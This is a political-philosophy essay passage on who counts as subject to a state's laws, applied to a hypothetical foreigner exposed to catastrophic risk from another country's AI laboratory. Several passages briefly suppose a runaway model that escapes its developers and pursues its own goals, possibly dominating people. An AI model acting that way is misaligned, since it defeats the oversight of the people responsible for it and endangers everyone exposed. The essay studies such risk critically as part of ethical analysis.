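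That idea seems mistaken in any case. Parents and the state may both forbid a teenager to drink. Both mean to rule out the same temptation, and the teenager can coherently be under both orders. Cass concedes more than necessary by accepting Beckman's argument where two states regulate the same conduct.

Even if Beckman is right about exclusionary reasons, it is hard to see why a foreign government's claim should have to defeat its rivals before it counts. On his own theory, a government's claim can create subjects even if it is false. Two governments can make conflicting claims, just as two neighbors can each claim to be the sole owner of a strip of garden, even though they cannot both be right.

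Beckman's stronger argument is that few people outside a country accept its laws as standards for their own conduct. But this argument depends on whose acceptance matters. Beckman counts dissidents as subjects because the people around them accept the government. He would have to explain why Spaniards' acceptance of their government cannot, in the same way, make a Chilean subject to Spanish law.

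### Pinochet, BNP Paribas and the Eritrean tax

Something close to this happened in 1998, when a Spanish judge issued a warrant for the arrest of Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, who was in London. Spanish law at the time allowed Spain's courts to try foreigners for crimes against humanity committed abroad. British police arrested Pinochet, and British institutions decided what happened next. In 1999 the House of Lords ruled that Britain could extradite him only for torture committed after late 1988, because British law had not made torture abroad a crime before then. That removed most of the Spanish charges. The British government released him in 2000 because of his health.

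Beckman concludes that Pinochet was subject only to the authority of the state he was in. The case shows that Spain needed Britain's permission to take custody of him, but Spanish law could still have forbidden him to have people tortured. If Pinochet had flown to Madrid instead, Spanish courts could have ruled on his case without asking Britain. Whether Spain's prohibition had covered his conduct as dictator should not depend on where he later went for medical treatment.

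Under the effects doctrine, which American courts have developed since 1945, the United States claims the right to regulate conduct abroad that has certain effects at home. It uses the doctrine against foreign cartels and bribery, among other things. The law professor Austen Parrish objects that this penalizes foreigners under rules they had almost no power to change. He argues that people should have some voice in the laws that control their conduct.

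Beckman's main example is the French bank BNP Paribas, which moved money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba in breach of American sanctions. Beckman puts the penalty at 10 billion dollars, but it was lower. After the bank pleaded guilty, a federal judge in New York ordered it in May 2015 to forfeit about 8.83 billion dollars and pay a fine of 140 million. The case is a weaker example of law reaching abroad than Beckman suggests, because the bank sent the payments through the American financial system and so part of the conduct took place in the United States.

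Beckman argues that the bank paid because it needed access to the American market, and that giving in to pressure does not make anyone a subject. A 1996 EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions laws, bars courts from giving effect to judgments based on them, and lets companies recover their losses. For Beckman, Europe's power to block these laws shows that American law has effect there only when Europe permits it.

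But the regulation applies only to the American laws it lists. These included the sanctions on Cuba but not those on Sudan, which accounted for most of the money in the BNP case. So Europe had not blocked the American claim over most of what the bank did. Beckman would say the claim was effective only because Europe tolerated it. But American lawmakers still made the rule and expected the bank to follow it.

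Andrić imagines a country, Lazyland, that saves itself trouble by adopting whatever traffic laws its neighbor Bureaucracia has. When Bureaucracia considers a speed limit, the Lazylanders will be bound by the result, but they seem to have no claim to vote on it, because they chose the arrangement and the Bureaucracians are not trying to govern them. Andrić uses the case against the view that being legally bound by a decision is enough to entitle someone to a vote. In the BNP case, by contrast, the United States did mean to govern the bank's conduct, and Europe merely had not stopped it. If a state's attempt to govern people gives them a reason to have a say, that reason remains even when their host state tolerates the attempt.

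Eritrea asks its citizens abroad for 2 percent of their income, although many of them fled the country. Its embassies and consulates work out what each person owes. Those who refuse may be unable to renew a passport, settle an inheritance or return to Eritrea. Canada ordered the consulate in Toronto to stop collecting the tax, and Swedish authorities encouraged residents to report attempts to collect it. Beckman concludes that Eritrea can pressure its citizens in these countries but has no authority over them, because they are under the exclusive authority of the state where they live.

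Beckman also says that Eritreans in Sweden were in effect legally required not to pay. That does not follow, because forbidding officials to collect a tax does not forbid people to pay it. More importantly, this case meets much of what Beckman's account requires, since officials of a working government apply a rule to a particular person and tell her what she must do. An exile who complains that the government demands her money without giving her a vote seems to be making an ordinary democratic complaint. People in Asmara could make the same complaint, because Eritrea has never held a national election.

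Beckman's account sets the firmest limit on foreign authority, but in all three cases it does so by assuming that the host state's power to refuse determines whether the foreign state has addressed anyone. It seems better to say that a state can make foreigners its addressees when it directs a rule at them and its institutions are prepared to apply it. This would include the Eritrean exile and BNP Paribas, and probably people covered by universal jurisdiction, at least where prosecutors use it. Whether the state has enough acceptance among these people to count as an authority over them remains a difficult question for the legal-authority reading.

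### Whom AI law addresses abroad

Governments have already written AI rules that apply to people outside their territory. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies under Article 2 to any "provider", roughly a developer, that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers of AI systems, and foreign organizations that use them, if the output is used in the EU. The other businesses covered are importers, distributors, certain manufacturers and the EU representatives of foreign providers.

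The US Commerce Department requires licenses to send advanced AI chips to certain countries and buyers, and the requirement still applies after the chips have left the United States. Since October 2022 it has also covered some advanced chips made entirely abroad, if the manufacturer relied on American technology. A company may therefore need an American license to ship a chip from one foreign country to another.

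| Rule | Who abroad must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer a general-purpose model in the EU | Document the model, publish a summary of its training content and appoint an EU representative, with some exemptions for open models |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer one of the most capable models in the EU | Also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, and report serious incidents |
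| EU AI Act | Developers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU | Meet the duties the Act sets for that kind of system |
| US export controls | Companies that resell or move controlled chips | Get a license before sending them to a restricted country or buyer |
| US export controls | Manufacturers that use American technology to make certain advanced chips | Get a license before supplying them to a restricted country or buyer |

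In January 2025 the Commerce Department went further, issuing a rule that required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. On Beckman's account, a rule addresses nobody if the agency that issued it declines to apply it, however the rule is worded.

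The rules in the table apply to people who make, sell, move or use something. None of them requires a person abroad to do anything merely because an AI system might harm that person. The last entry in Article 2 of the AI Act does cover "affected persons that are located in the Union", but those people are inside the EU, and the Act gives them rights, such as the right to complain to a regulator, rather than obligations. A law can apply to people by protecting them without requiring their obedience.

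The wide-scope reading would include people who only bear the risk. On this reading, the AI Act requires everyone in the world to test their AI model *if* they offer a powerful one in the EU, so it also applies to a fisherman in Peru. But he would get a vote because he might one day sell an AI model, not because one might harm him. Goodin and Arrhenius have pointed out that a wide-scope reading can include the right people for the wrong reason.

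If a law's wording determines who is subject to it, the foreigners with the clearest claim to a say in AI law are the developers. Suppose country A is the United States and Mara's country, B, belongs to the EU. When the laboratory in A offers its model in the EU, European lawmakers tell the laboratory what to do, so Goodin's argument supports giving the people who run it a say in European law. American lawmakers may also have addressed Mara, for example in a law against helping terrorists anywhere in the world, and she could then claim a vote on that law. She would have no such claim on the rules for testing the model, because they impose duties only on the laboratory.

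## Whether threats and force make foreigners subjects

A addresses its safety rules only to the laboratory, but on the factual-power reading Mara could still be a subject if someone coerces her, by threats or physical force. Governments coerce foreigners at their borders every day, and Arash Abizadeh argues that foreigners should therefore have a say in how those borders work.

### Abizadeh's argument about borders

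Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, starts from personal autonomy, the ideal of people having some control over their own lives. In outline, the argument is:

1. Coercion invades the autonomy of the people subject to it.
2. A state must therefore either stop coercing people or justify the coercion to them.
3. To justify coercion democratically, the state must let those people take part, as free and equal participants, in the political process that produces it.
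4. A state's border regime subjects outsiders to coercion.
5. So the state owes outsiders a say in its border regime.

For premise 1, Abizadeh draws on Joseph Raz's account of autonomy. According to Raz, an autonomous person needs the mental capacity to make plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence, meaning freedom from subjection to someone else's will through coercion or manipulation. Coercion sometimes damages the capacity or the options, but Abizadeh holds that it always invades independence. A slave might have plenty of good options and no wish to leave, yet still be subject to the master's will because trying to leave would bring a beating. A natural disaster could leave someone with far fewer options without subjecting them to anyone's will.

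Premise 3 makes the argument democratic. As Abizadeh uses the terms, a liberal asks whether a state *could* justify its laws to everyone, given their interests and their standing as free and equal people. An enlightened autocrat's laws might pass that test. A democrat also requires that the people who live under the laws have a real part in making them.

Abizadeh argues that premise 4 holds even though most foreigners never go near the border, because a state can subject people to coercion without actually coercing them. A state threatens all its residents with prison for murder, including the great majority who would never kill anyone. In the same way, the United States subjects Mexicans and Zambians to coercion whether they are turned back, stay home for fear of arrest, get across anyway, or never thought of going.

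This gives billions of people a claim to a say in American border policy, though Abizadeh does not think they should all have an equal one. Foreigners for whom entry has little value would get the weakest rights to take part. Those who need entry to have a decent range of options would get much stronger rights, and citizens perhaps the strongest.

Abizadeh (2012), in *On the Demos and its Kin*, extended the argument from borders to political power in general, which makes the demos "in principle unbounded". Abizadeh adds that people can be subject to political power without a legal duty to comply, since "it is sufficient that the state subject them to coercion" (quoted in Rodin, 2025, *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*). Because this argument does not rely on a duty, Beckman's objection that coercion creates none does not apply to it.

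Rodin's own objection is practical: a state must be able to make decisions at short notice without first working out who should make them, and it can't enfranchise everyone who complains of coercion. But Abizadeh offers the unbounded demos as a standard for criticizing institutions, not as a plan for designing them. A state can fall short of that standard and still govern, as states did when they denied women the vote.

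Andrić raises a harder problem by adding police to the story of Lazyland, the country that adopts the traffic laws of its neighbor, Bureaucracia. At Lazyland's request, Bureaucracia's officers patrol Lazyland's highways and fine drivers who break those laws. A foreign state now coerces the Lazylanders, but they still seem to have no claim to vote on Bureaucracia's speed limit, because they invited the police and can send them home. This suggests that coercion does not always entitle people to a say in the law behind it. Foreigners at a border, however, have usually not agreed to be policed.

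David Miller accepts that people whom a democracy coerces have a claim to be included in it, but he argues in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that border controls only prevent foreigners from doing one specific thing. As Mendoza (2020) explains in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, this leaves their other options open. Abizadeh (2010) replies in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* that if Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter if he eats at a particular Thai restaurant, she is coercing him even though he is free to eat anywhere else. He adds that many ordinary laws, including those against murder and trespass, only forbid particular acts. If prevention needed no democratic justification, a government could pass most of its criminal law without consulting anyone. This reply seems decisive, at least where the state backs its prohibition with force.

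### The parts of a threat

Philosophers often begin with the robber who says "Give me your wallet, or I'll shoot you", which Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, calls a "demand/threat". It has four parts:

- **An agent:** someone makes the threat.
- **A demand:** the agent wants the victim to do something, or not to do it.
- **A conditional penalty:** whether the agent imposes the penalty depends on what the victim does.
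- **An intention to steer:** the agent makes the threat because the penalty will give the victim a reason to comply.

Abizadeh's more formal definition includes all four. It also requires the agent to communicate the threat, and the victim to believe that the agent is able and willing to carry it out. If the threatened penalty is physical force against the victim, Abizadeh thinks the threat alone subjects the victim to coercion, even if the victim defies it.

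Some things people call threats lack these parts. *Notes to Coercion*, from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, gives the example "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you". The harm depends on the weather, which the victim cannot affect, so the speaker is not trying to get the victim to do anything.

Physical force, unlike a threat, can work without the victim doing anything. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* contrasts the robber, who needs the victim to act, with someone who pushes another person to the floor or locks them up. Police officers can carry a sleeping protester off a road without making a demand or needing the protester's cooperation.

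On Abizadeh's account, a state subjects people to this kind of coercion when its agents intentionally use force on their bodies, or confine them, in a way that would normally prevent them from doing something they could otherwise do. A state also does this when it authorizes agents to use such force and they stand ready to use it. The authorization can be secret because, unlike a threat, which must be heard to put pressure on anyone, an order to seize a dissident subjects the dissident to coercion immediately.

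### A guard, a missile and a laboratory

Suppose a guard at A's border tells a migrant, "If you cross this line, I'll lock you up." This has all the parts of a threat, since the guard is using the prospect of detention to try to keep the migrant out. If the migrant crosses anyway, the guard can also use physical force.

Suppose A's armed forces fire a missile at a man in another country without warning. They demand nothing of him, so he could not have saved himself by complying. On Abizadeh's account this is still coercion, because A deliberately uses force on his body and takes away all his options. On the same account, he was subject to coercion from the day officials secretly authorized the strike. Kiener defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does, and killing a man may not control what he does. But if force without a threat can make anyone a subject,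 this seems a strong example.

The man would be claiming a say in the law that lets A strike people abroad. Abizadeh thinks people subject to a law should be able to take part in making it, but not that officials must democratically justify each use of force to the person who suffers it. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a critique of Abizadeh, argues that a state needs democratic legitimation only from people who are subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. This condition might exclude the victim of a single strike, but probably not villagers who have had armed drones overhead for years.

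The laboratory in Mara's case is an agent, and its work may harm her, but the other parts of a threat are missing. It wants nothing from her, so she can't lower the risk by giving in, and its developers would have trained the same model if she had never existed.

The laboratory does not use physical force on her either. If someone else used the model to start an epidemic, that person would be attacking her with a tool the laboratory had supplied. If the developers lost control of the model, she might die even though no human had decided to use force. A's government has authorized work that it presumably hopes will harm nobody, which is very different from authorizing a strike.

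| | Guard and migrant | Missile and victim | Laboratory and Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Guard acting for A | A's armed forces | Laboratory |
| Demand | Stay out | None | None |
| Conditional penalty | Detention for crossing | None | None |
| Intention to steer the victim's conduct | Yes | No | No |
| Physical force | Ready for use | Yes | None |

The neighbor whom the missile also kills is in a position closer to Mara's, because A did not aim at her and would have been content to miss her. It is debatable whether A used force *against* the neighbor, but A deliberately released the force that killed her, whereas the laboratory has released none.

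A does coerce Mara in one way that involves the laboratory. If she flew there and tried to break in and switch off the computers, the police would stop her. The Canadian law that Abizadeh cites authorizes force against trespassers in general, so on his view she would have a claim to a say in A's trespass law, and in its immigration law too. But she would have the same claim if the building were a bakery, so the claim has nothing to do with the danger from the model and gives her no say in the rules for testing it.

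### Counting risk as coercion

This definition of coercion may seem too narrow, because the laboratory can make Mara less free without giving her orders. A catastrophe could take away nearly all her options. Even if none occurs, the risk may force people in B to take precautions, such as paying for vaccine stocks and emergency hospitals they would not otherwise need.

Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice* (2011), makes the best case for a wider concept of coercion. She argues that the usual one leaves out some constraints on freedom that a state or other agent should have to justify. According to Wollner's (2013) review of her work, she holds that an agent commits interactional coercion whenever it foreseeably and avoidably places a non-trivial constraint on another agent's freedom. She also describes systemic coercion, in which a system of rules has such an effect even if no single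 agent brings it about.

The laboratory seems to fit this definition. Its developers can foresee the risk and could avoid creating it, and losing one's life is not trivial. It is less clear that the risk constrains Mara's freedom if the catastrophe never happens. Precautions constrain the people who take or pay for them, but she may never hear of the model, and B may take no precautions. If losing the option of living without this risk counts as a constraint, then anyone who creates a risk constrains everyone exposed to it.

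The wider concept would also count many other decisions as coercion. Drivers make pedestrians wait at the curb. A central bank that raises interest rates can put a mortgage out of reach for families abroad. The US Congress closes a market to a foreign exporter when it imposes a tariff, and the woman in Nozick's example deprives the men she rejects of an option they badly wanted. All these constraints are foreseeable and avoidable, and the people constrained would not call them trivial. If all these decisions are coercive, then coercing someone is hardly different from affecting them, and the all-subjected principle becomes the all-affected principle.

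Valentini can resist some of these examples, because she wants "coercion" to cover only constraints that need special justification. The woman need not justify her choice of husband to anyone, so she would not be coercing the men. But this means that Valentini must decide which constraints need justifying before she can call any of them coercion. If the laboratory owes Mara a justification, it does so for some other reason, such as the severity of the risk, and calling the risk coercion does not help explain why.

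A could also provide such a justification without giving Mara a say. Valentini asked which principles of justice apply between countries and across the world, not who should take part in which decision. A might owe Mara a justification of the liberal kind, under which it takes her interests seriously without consulting her.

The wide sense of "coercion" also doesn't fit Abizadeh's argument, which defends premise 1 by saying that coercion puts one person under another's will. An imposed risk may reduce people's options, as a natural disaster would, without anyone trying to direct what they do. So showing that the laboratory coerces Mara in the wide sense isn't enough to apply Abizadeh's defense of premise 1, which assumes the narrow sense.

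Abizadeh leaves open that methods other than physical force might coercively take away people's options. But he still requires an intentional act, or the authorization of one, that would *normally* have this effect. Training a model normally produces a usable model, and a catastrophe would be abnormal. That could change if the risk were so high that disaster was the expected outcome, since going ahead would then look more like firing the missile with the neighbor in the house.

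The laboratory could still have power over someone without coercing them. Abizadeh himself says that independence, as he uses the term, is close to the republican ideal of freedom from domination, which people can lack even when nobody threatens them.

### Threats backed by AI

A state can also use AI to coerce another state in the ordinary sense. Suppose A has models that find weaknesses in software much faster than B can repair them. A's government tells B's that it will shut down B's power grid unless B hands over a disputed fishing ground, and the models make this threat credible. It involves an agent, a demand and a penalty that depends on B's response, and A makes the threat to get the fishing ground.

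Here the danger to B comes from how A's government could use the AI, not from any fault in it. A model that reliably does what that government wants is more useful for extortion than one that might not. Better safety engineering could therefore make an accident less likely while leaving A at least as able to coerce B.

A addresses its threat to B's government, not to Mara. She is closer to a hostage, since she will lose heat and light if her government refuses. Valentini treats interference between states as interactional coercion, and even on a narrower definition of coercion, A clearly coerces B's government. It is less clear that A coerces Mara, because A has not asked her to do anything and a blackout is not physical force in Abizadeh's sense.

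Even if she is, it would be strange to conclude that she should get a vote on the terms of the extortion. Premise 2 also allows the answer that A should stop. Giving people a say makes more sense where a state has a legitimate reason to keep coercing them, as it may at a border or in its criminal law.

Not every hard bargain over AI is a threat. Kiener explains that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. The difference depends on the baseline, meaning the situation we compare the proposal with. If A offers B access to its models for the first time in return for the fishing ground, B can refuse and be no worse off than before. But if B's hospitals already depend on the models and A says it will cut them off unless B gives up the fishing ground, refusing will leave B worse off than it had reason to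 expect.

Robert Nozick, who introduced this use of baselines in 1969, distinguished between what would normally happen and what morality requires. Where the two differ, he thought the baseline should be whichever the recipient prefers. B would rather keep the access it normally has, so by Nozick's test A is making a threat, even if B has no moral right to the models.

An offer may also be coercive if the person making it has blocked the alternatives. On the philosopher David Zimmerman's view, as Kiener describes it, an offer of a badly paid job is coercive if the person making it prevents the worker from looking for another one. A would do something similar if it stopped B from buying the chips B needed to build its own models, then offered B access to A's models in return for the fishing ground.

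A's government could also use the risk from the laboratory as a threat. Suppose it told B that it would let the laboratory drop its safeguards unless B lowered its tariffs. If B refused and A carried out the threat, Mara would face the same risk as if A had dropped the safeguards to save money. But A would have used that risk to try to make B's government lower its tariffs.

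## Whether living under unchecked power makes someone a subject

If A's government lets the laboratory drop its safeguards to save money, it decides how much danger Mara lives with, though it does not coerce her. Some political philosophers hold that being at another's mercy in this way is bad in itself, even if no harm follows. They call this condition *domination* and call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes but could stop him at any time.

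One version of the factual-power reading is based on domination and doesn't require threats or force. On this version, living under someone's unchecked power is enough to make a person a subject, even if nobody ever uses that power.

### Power that nobody has to use

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) first defines domination in a single choice. Another agent interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it, or misrepresenting it, or by credibly threatening to do so. Attaching a penalty to an option counts as replacing it, because the person can no longer choose the option without the penalty. An agent *dominates* the person in that choice if it can interfere more or less at will. For example, an employer who could fire workers for criticizing the government may let them say what they like at election time, but they then speak by permission, which Pettit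 does not count as freedom.

On this view, domination becomes clearly objectionable when it extends to a person's basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. People need enough protection, though not perfect protection, to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

A person can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who discovers years later that a neighbor could have had them arrested at any time was less free in those years than they thought. But Pettit thinks the agent with the power must know about it, because an agent unaware of its means of interfering isn't really able to interfere.

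Frank Lovett, who has written on the subject with Pettit, defines domination as dependence on a social relationship in which someone else holds arbitrary power (quoted in Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022, *Dominating Risk Impositions*). Lovett puts more weight on how hard it is to leave the relationship, so on his account a worker who could easily find another job depends little on even a tyrannical boss.

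Lovett and Pettit also differ over what makes power arbitrary. Lovett considers it arbitrary when no effective and publicly known rules or procedures limit its use, while Pettit considers it arbitrary when the people under it don't control it. If a council governs a town strictly by a published code that the townspeople did not write and cannot amend, its power is mostly not arbitrary by Lovett's test but is arbitrary by Pettit's.

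### From domination to a say

Republicans have a direct argument for democracy. A state interferes with everyone it governs by taxing and punishing them, and no individual can stop it alone, so it is everyone's master unless people control it together. In Pettit's account, people exercise this control by choosing who governs and by contesting what the government does in court, in the media or in the streets.

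Nobody gets their way every time under such a system. Pettit therefore proposes a "tough-luck test". If the government decides to build a prison near someone's house, that person should have good reason to think the decision was bad luck rather than a sign that officials were hostile or indifferent to people like them.

In *Democratic inclusion* (Bauböck, 2018), which combines Bauböck's theory of citizenship with replies from critics, Iseult Honohan gives a republican defense of the all-subjected principle. Bauböck had read the principle as mainly a demand for protection, which a benevolent autocrat who looked after everyone's interests might satisfy. Honohan replies that such an autocrat could still impose an arbitrary will on people at any time, and that removing this threat requires self-government. Her argument explains why people under a state's power need a say, but not who those people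 are.

Honohan's version covers only people whose subjection continues. Long-term residents need a vote because they lose more by leaving the longer they stay, while tourists, who can soon go home, need only protection. Would-be migrants get some protections and a chance to contest border law, but they get full membership only if their subjection to that law continues.

Mara's exposure could continue for decades, and she can't escape it by moving if the catastrophe would reach every country. But Honohan also ties membership to a shared life, in which people under one government depend on each other in many ways and have to settle their future together. Mara and the people of A have one danger in common and perhaps little else, so this defense would probably not make her a member of A's demos.

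David Owen, another contributor to the book, also defends the all-subjected principle, but only for deciding who elects the people who make ordinary laws. He gives that vote to all long-term residents, including foreigners, and reserves votes on the constitution for citizens, wherever they live. His argument for including residents builds on Dahl's view that adults are usually the best judges of their own interests, and that history gives little reason to trust anyone else to look after those interests. Owen adds that law constantly shapes a resident's work, property and private life.

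Owen gives less to outsiders whom a decision merely affects. They have a right to speak and to have the decision-makers consider their interests. Since nobody can assume this will happen, they also need a formal right to contest decisions that ignored them. If Mara is only affected, she would get this right without being anyone's subject.

Non-domination could also support a wider franchise than Honohan or Owen want. If people need a say wherever a state can interfere with them, foreigners seem to qualify, because a state can pollute their air or damage their economy without their consent. Republicans who would limit the vote to residents can answer that a state's power over foreigners is much weaker. Other governments limit that power, and a government that answers to its own people can object on their behalf. Foreigners would then need only limited control over the state, in proportion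 to its power over them.

That answer assumes that Mara's own government can protect her. The assumption is reasonable for tariffs, since B can impose tariffs of its own, but B may not be able to protect her from a catastrophic AI risk. It can't stop a runaway model at its border or order an inspection of a laboratory in A.

### Kolodny on inferiority

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed the complaint. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), which Pettit quotes at length, he argues that people have a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. On this view, the slave's position is wrong because he ranks below another human being. Being under someone's power is one way to rank below them, and getting less respect for no good reason is another. Such inequalities matter less when they are brief, confined to a narrow matter or easy to escape.

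According to Pettit, Kolodny also thinks that people have to register the inequality in some way. The stronger person might use the power or welcome it, or the weaker one might submit to it or fear it. Pettit objects that the stronger person's goodwill could then end the other's inferiority without ending their dependence. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If he never used that power and was sorry to have it, Nora might not be his inferior on this view, but she would still depend on his staying that way.

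Kolodny's view also gives an odd result in Mara's case. She has never heard of the laboratory, so on this view she is not yet anyone's inferior. A newspaper article that frightened her might help make her one without changing the risk. Kolodny also requires a genuine relationship between the two parties and holds that only individual people can be superiors. Mara would therefore have to be the inferior of particular officials or executives, who have probably never heard of her.

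Even so, Kolodny points to an inequality that Pettit's account can miss. He suggests that officials' power need not make citizens their inferiors if certain conditions hold, such as everyone under that power having an equal opportunity to influence it. Mara may face the same danger as a voter in A, but the voter has some influence over the safety rules and she has none. Even if A's officials were scrupulously careful, she could still ask why that voter should count for more in a decision about both their lives.

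Kolodny also argues that if a mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, nobody can escape it, because any large group could in principle join forces against any individual. Pettit replies by distinguishing power that an agent already has from power that some agent might come to have. A crowd of strangers who have never thought of acting together does not already have such power. Likewise, the chance that some country will one day build a dangerous model does not put Mara under anyone's power today. A's laboratory is different because it already has the staff, the computers and the government's permission.

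### How an imposed risk could dominate

In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, and slashed the tires. One of the cars had nearly hit a local couple's ten-year-old son. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother complained.

Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that people in this position have a serious complaint even if no car ever hits them. Companies had moved their tests to Arizona because its rules were lax, and nobody had to consult the people who would be walking and driving near the cars. Pedestrians' safety depended on the companies' decisions, which they could make as they pleased and with impunity. Maheshwari and Nyholm do not claim that imposing a risk on someone always dominates them. A swimming coach exposes a pupil to some risk, but the pupil can easily find another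 coach.

The same reasoning gives Mara what is probably her best argument for being a subject:

1. An agent dominates a person if it can interfere at will with that person's basic liberties and the person has no adequate control over whether it does.
2. Making all of someone's options more dangerous is a way of interfering with them.
3. The laboratory can raise or lower the danger to Mara as it chooses, within limits that A's government can tighten or relax.
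4. Neither of them answers to Mara, or to anyone acting for her, for how it uses this power.
5. So the laboratory and A's government dominate Mara.

Premise 2 fits Pettit's definition fairly well. He says an agent can replace an option by making a bad consequence more likely for anyone who chooses it. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, whose work Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss, compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's way. The traps leave that person fewer safe paths, even if they never step on a trap.

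Premise 3 does not require anyone in A to be malicious or careless. If the laboratory's engineers are conscientious and A's ministers take the risk of epidemics seriously, Mara is much safer than she would otherwise be, but like the slave with the kind master, she owes her safety to other people's good character.

Premise 4 would be false if B could make A change its rules, for example by cutting off something the laboratory needed, and B's government acted for people like Mara. It is true if A can listen to B's ambassador and then change nothing.

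The argument also helps show whose power Mara is under. The laboratory decides how to build the model, but A's government has final control because it can stop the project. If it could not, the laboratory would have final control. Mara can complain to either. Pettit says a complaint about domination can properly go to a bystander who could put things right, even one who is not to blame. But if several laboratories are racing one another, there may be no one whose restraint would lower the risk. Mara's exposure might then come from what Clarissa Rile Hayward, in *Autonomy, Affectedness, and Associations* (Fung and Gray, 2024), calls structural power, which may not be explained by any identifiable person's decision.

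### An accident is not an exercise of will

Pettit holds that agents interfere only when they do so knowingly, so a storm that destroys a house dominates nobody. A master who beats a slave does what he wants to do, but if the developers lost control of their model, the result would be something they desperately wanted to avoid. A catastrophe that nobody chose can therefore look more like the storm than like the beating.

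But although the catastrophe would be an accident, training the model despite the risk is a decision, and so is permitting the training. Similarly, a government that licenses a dam above a village without checking the foundations chooses to expose the villagers to the risk of a flood, even though it does not choose the flood. Pettit himself says an agent can have a dominating power to act with negligent indifference to other people's interests, and Maheshwari and Nyholm count negligence as one way of exercising such power. A's government also makes a choice if it passes no safety law, as long as it knows about the danger and could pass one.

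Pettit's condition that the powerful know about their power raises an objection to this reply. A laboratory that measured the danger would dominate Mara, but one that never ran the tests might not, so the condition would reward laboratories for not testing. The best answer is that a laboratory that has skipped the tests usually knows it has skipped them, and so knows that it is exposing other people to whatever danger there turns out to be. The objection succeeds only for dangers that nobody could have been expected to foresee, which do not include catastrophic risk from frontier models.

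Any power the developers have over Mara ends when they lose control of the model in the accident, because they can no longer protect her or harm her with it. The model might then have power over her. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it represents its circumstances and uses those representations to achieve a goal reliably as they change. A runaway model that pursued its own goals could meet that definition, so it could perhaps dominate people itself.

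### The developers share the danger

The master can pick out one slave to punish, but the laboratory can't expose Mara to a global catastrophe without exposing everyone else, including its own staff and their children.

Pettit's account of the state shows why domination doesn't require singling people out. He distinguishes a government's power to discriminate, by treating similar people differently, from its discretion over which laws to impose on everyone alike. The rule of law can remove the power to discriminate, but a government without that power still dominates its citizens if it can impose any uniform law it likes, whatever they think. In the same way, the laboratory can have power over Mara by having power over everybody.

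The laboratory's leaders share the danger, but this does not cancel their power over Mara either. Maheshwari and Nyholm imagine two drunk drivers on the same road and argue that each dominates the other, because each could kill the other. Mara is worse off than either driver because she can't endanger the laboratory in return. Its leaders also chose the risk and may get rich from it, while she had no say.

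A better version of this objection relies on the account that Maheshwari and Nyholm take from Pettit, in which arbitrary power is power that an agent can use with impunity. Nobody can bring about their own death with impunity. But the laboratory's power over Mara includes the power to run the risk of catastrophe as well as the power to cause it. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the laboratory will run the risk with impunity 99 times in 100. The danger to themselves gives the developers a good reason to be careful, which benefits Mara a lot, but it gives her no control over how careful they are.

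### The risk does not tell Mara what to do

Unlike a slave, who has to keep the master happy, Mara can live exactly as she would have if nobody had built the model. If domination means that another person's will controls someone's choices, it is hard to see which of her choices the laboratory controls.

Coercion by threat requires an intention to steer the victim, but an agent interferes in Pettit's sense just by knowingly removing an option. An official who closes a mountain road interferes with everyone who would have used it, even if the official doesn't care where they go instead. Death removes every option a person has, so a power to expose someone to death is a power over all their basic liberties.

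Maheshwari and Nyholm add that people at risk often do change how they live. Someone who fears an attack on the street may pay for taxis or stay at home. People may also try to please those who control the risk. B's ministers might stop criticizing A in the hope of seeing the laboratory's test results. But this can't be the whole reply, since Mara knows nothing about the risk and changes nothing. Her case rests on what the laboratory could do to her options.

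The objection still has some force, because the power to kill someone differs from the power to run their life. If the all-subjected principle is attractive because people who are governed should govern, a critic can accept that the laboratory dominates Mara and still deny that it governs her. She would then have a claim to some control over this one power, which is much less than membership in A's demos.

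### What control would be enough

If developers were kinder, Mara would be safer but no less dependent on them. Republican theorists want control over the powerful that works regardless of what the powerful want. This control can be partial, because domination comes in degrees.

A vote in A's elections is the most familiar form. It would give Mara a share in choosing the government that permits the training, but also a share in decisions about A's schools and pensions, which have nothing to do with the risk. If A's own voters usually outnumbered the foreigners, she might lose every time. Whether she could regard those losses as tough luck would depend on whether the system made A's officials take her life as seriously as a citizen's.

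A right to contest the decision addresses the risk more directly. Under Owen's version, Mara could challenge a decision that had ignored her interests, but not one that had weighed them fairly and gone against her. A would still make the final decision but could no longer ignore her interests. This right might come close to passing the tough-luck test, provided whoever heard her challenge was independent of A's government and could halt the training while hearing it.

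Liability would let victims sue the laboratory for the harm it caused. This would remove some of its impunity, and the prospect of paying could make it more careful. But a laboratory worth 100 billion dollars can't pay for a catastrophe that costs 10 trillion, and it would lose no more than if the damage had been 100 billion. People killed in the catastrophe couldn't collect compensation. Maheshwari and Nyholm also point out that people can be compensated and still be dominated, since money need not change who decides about the next risk.

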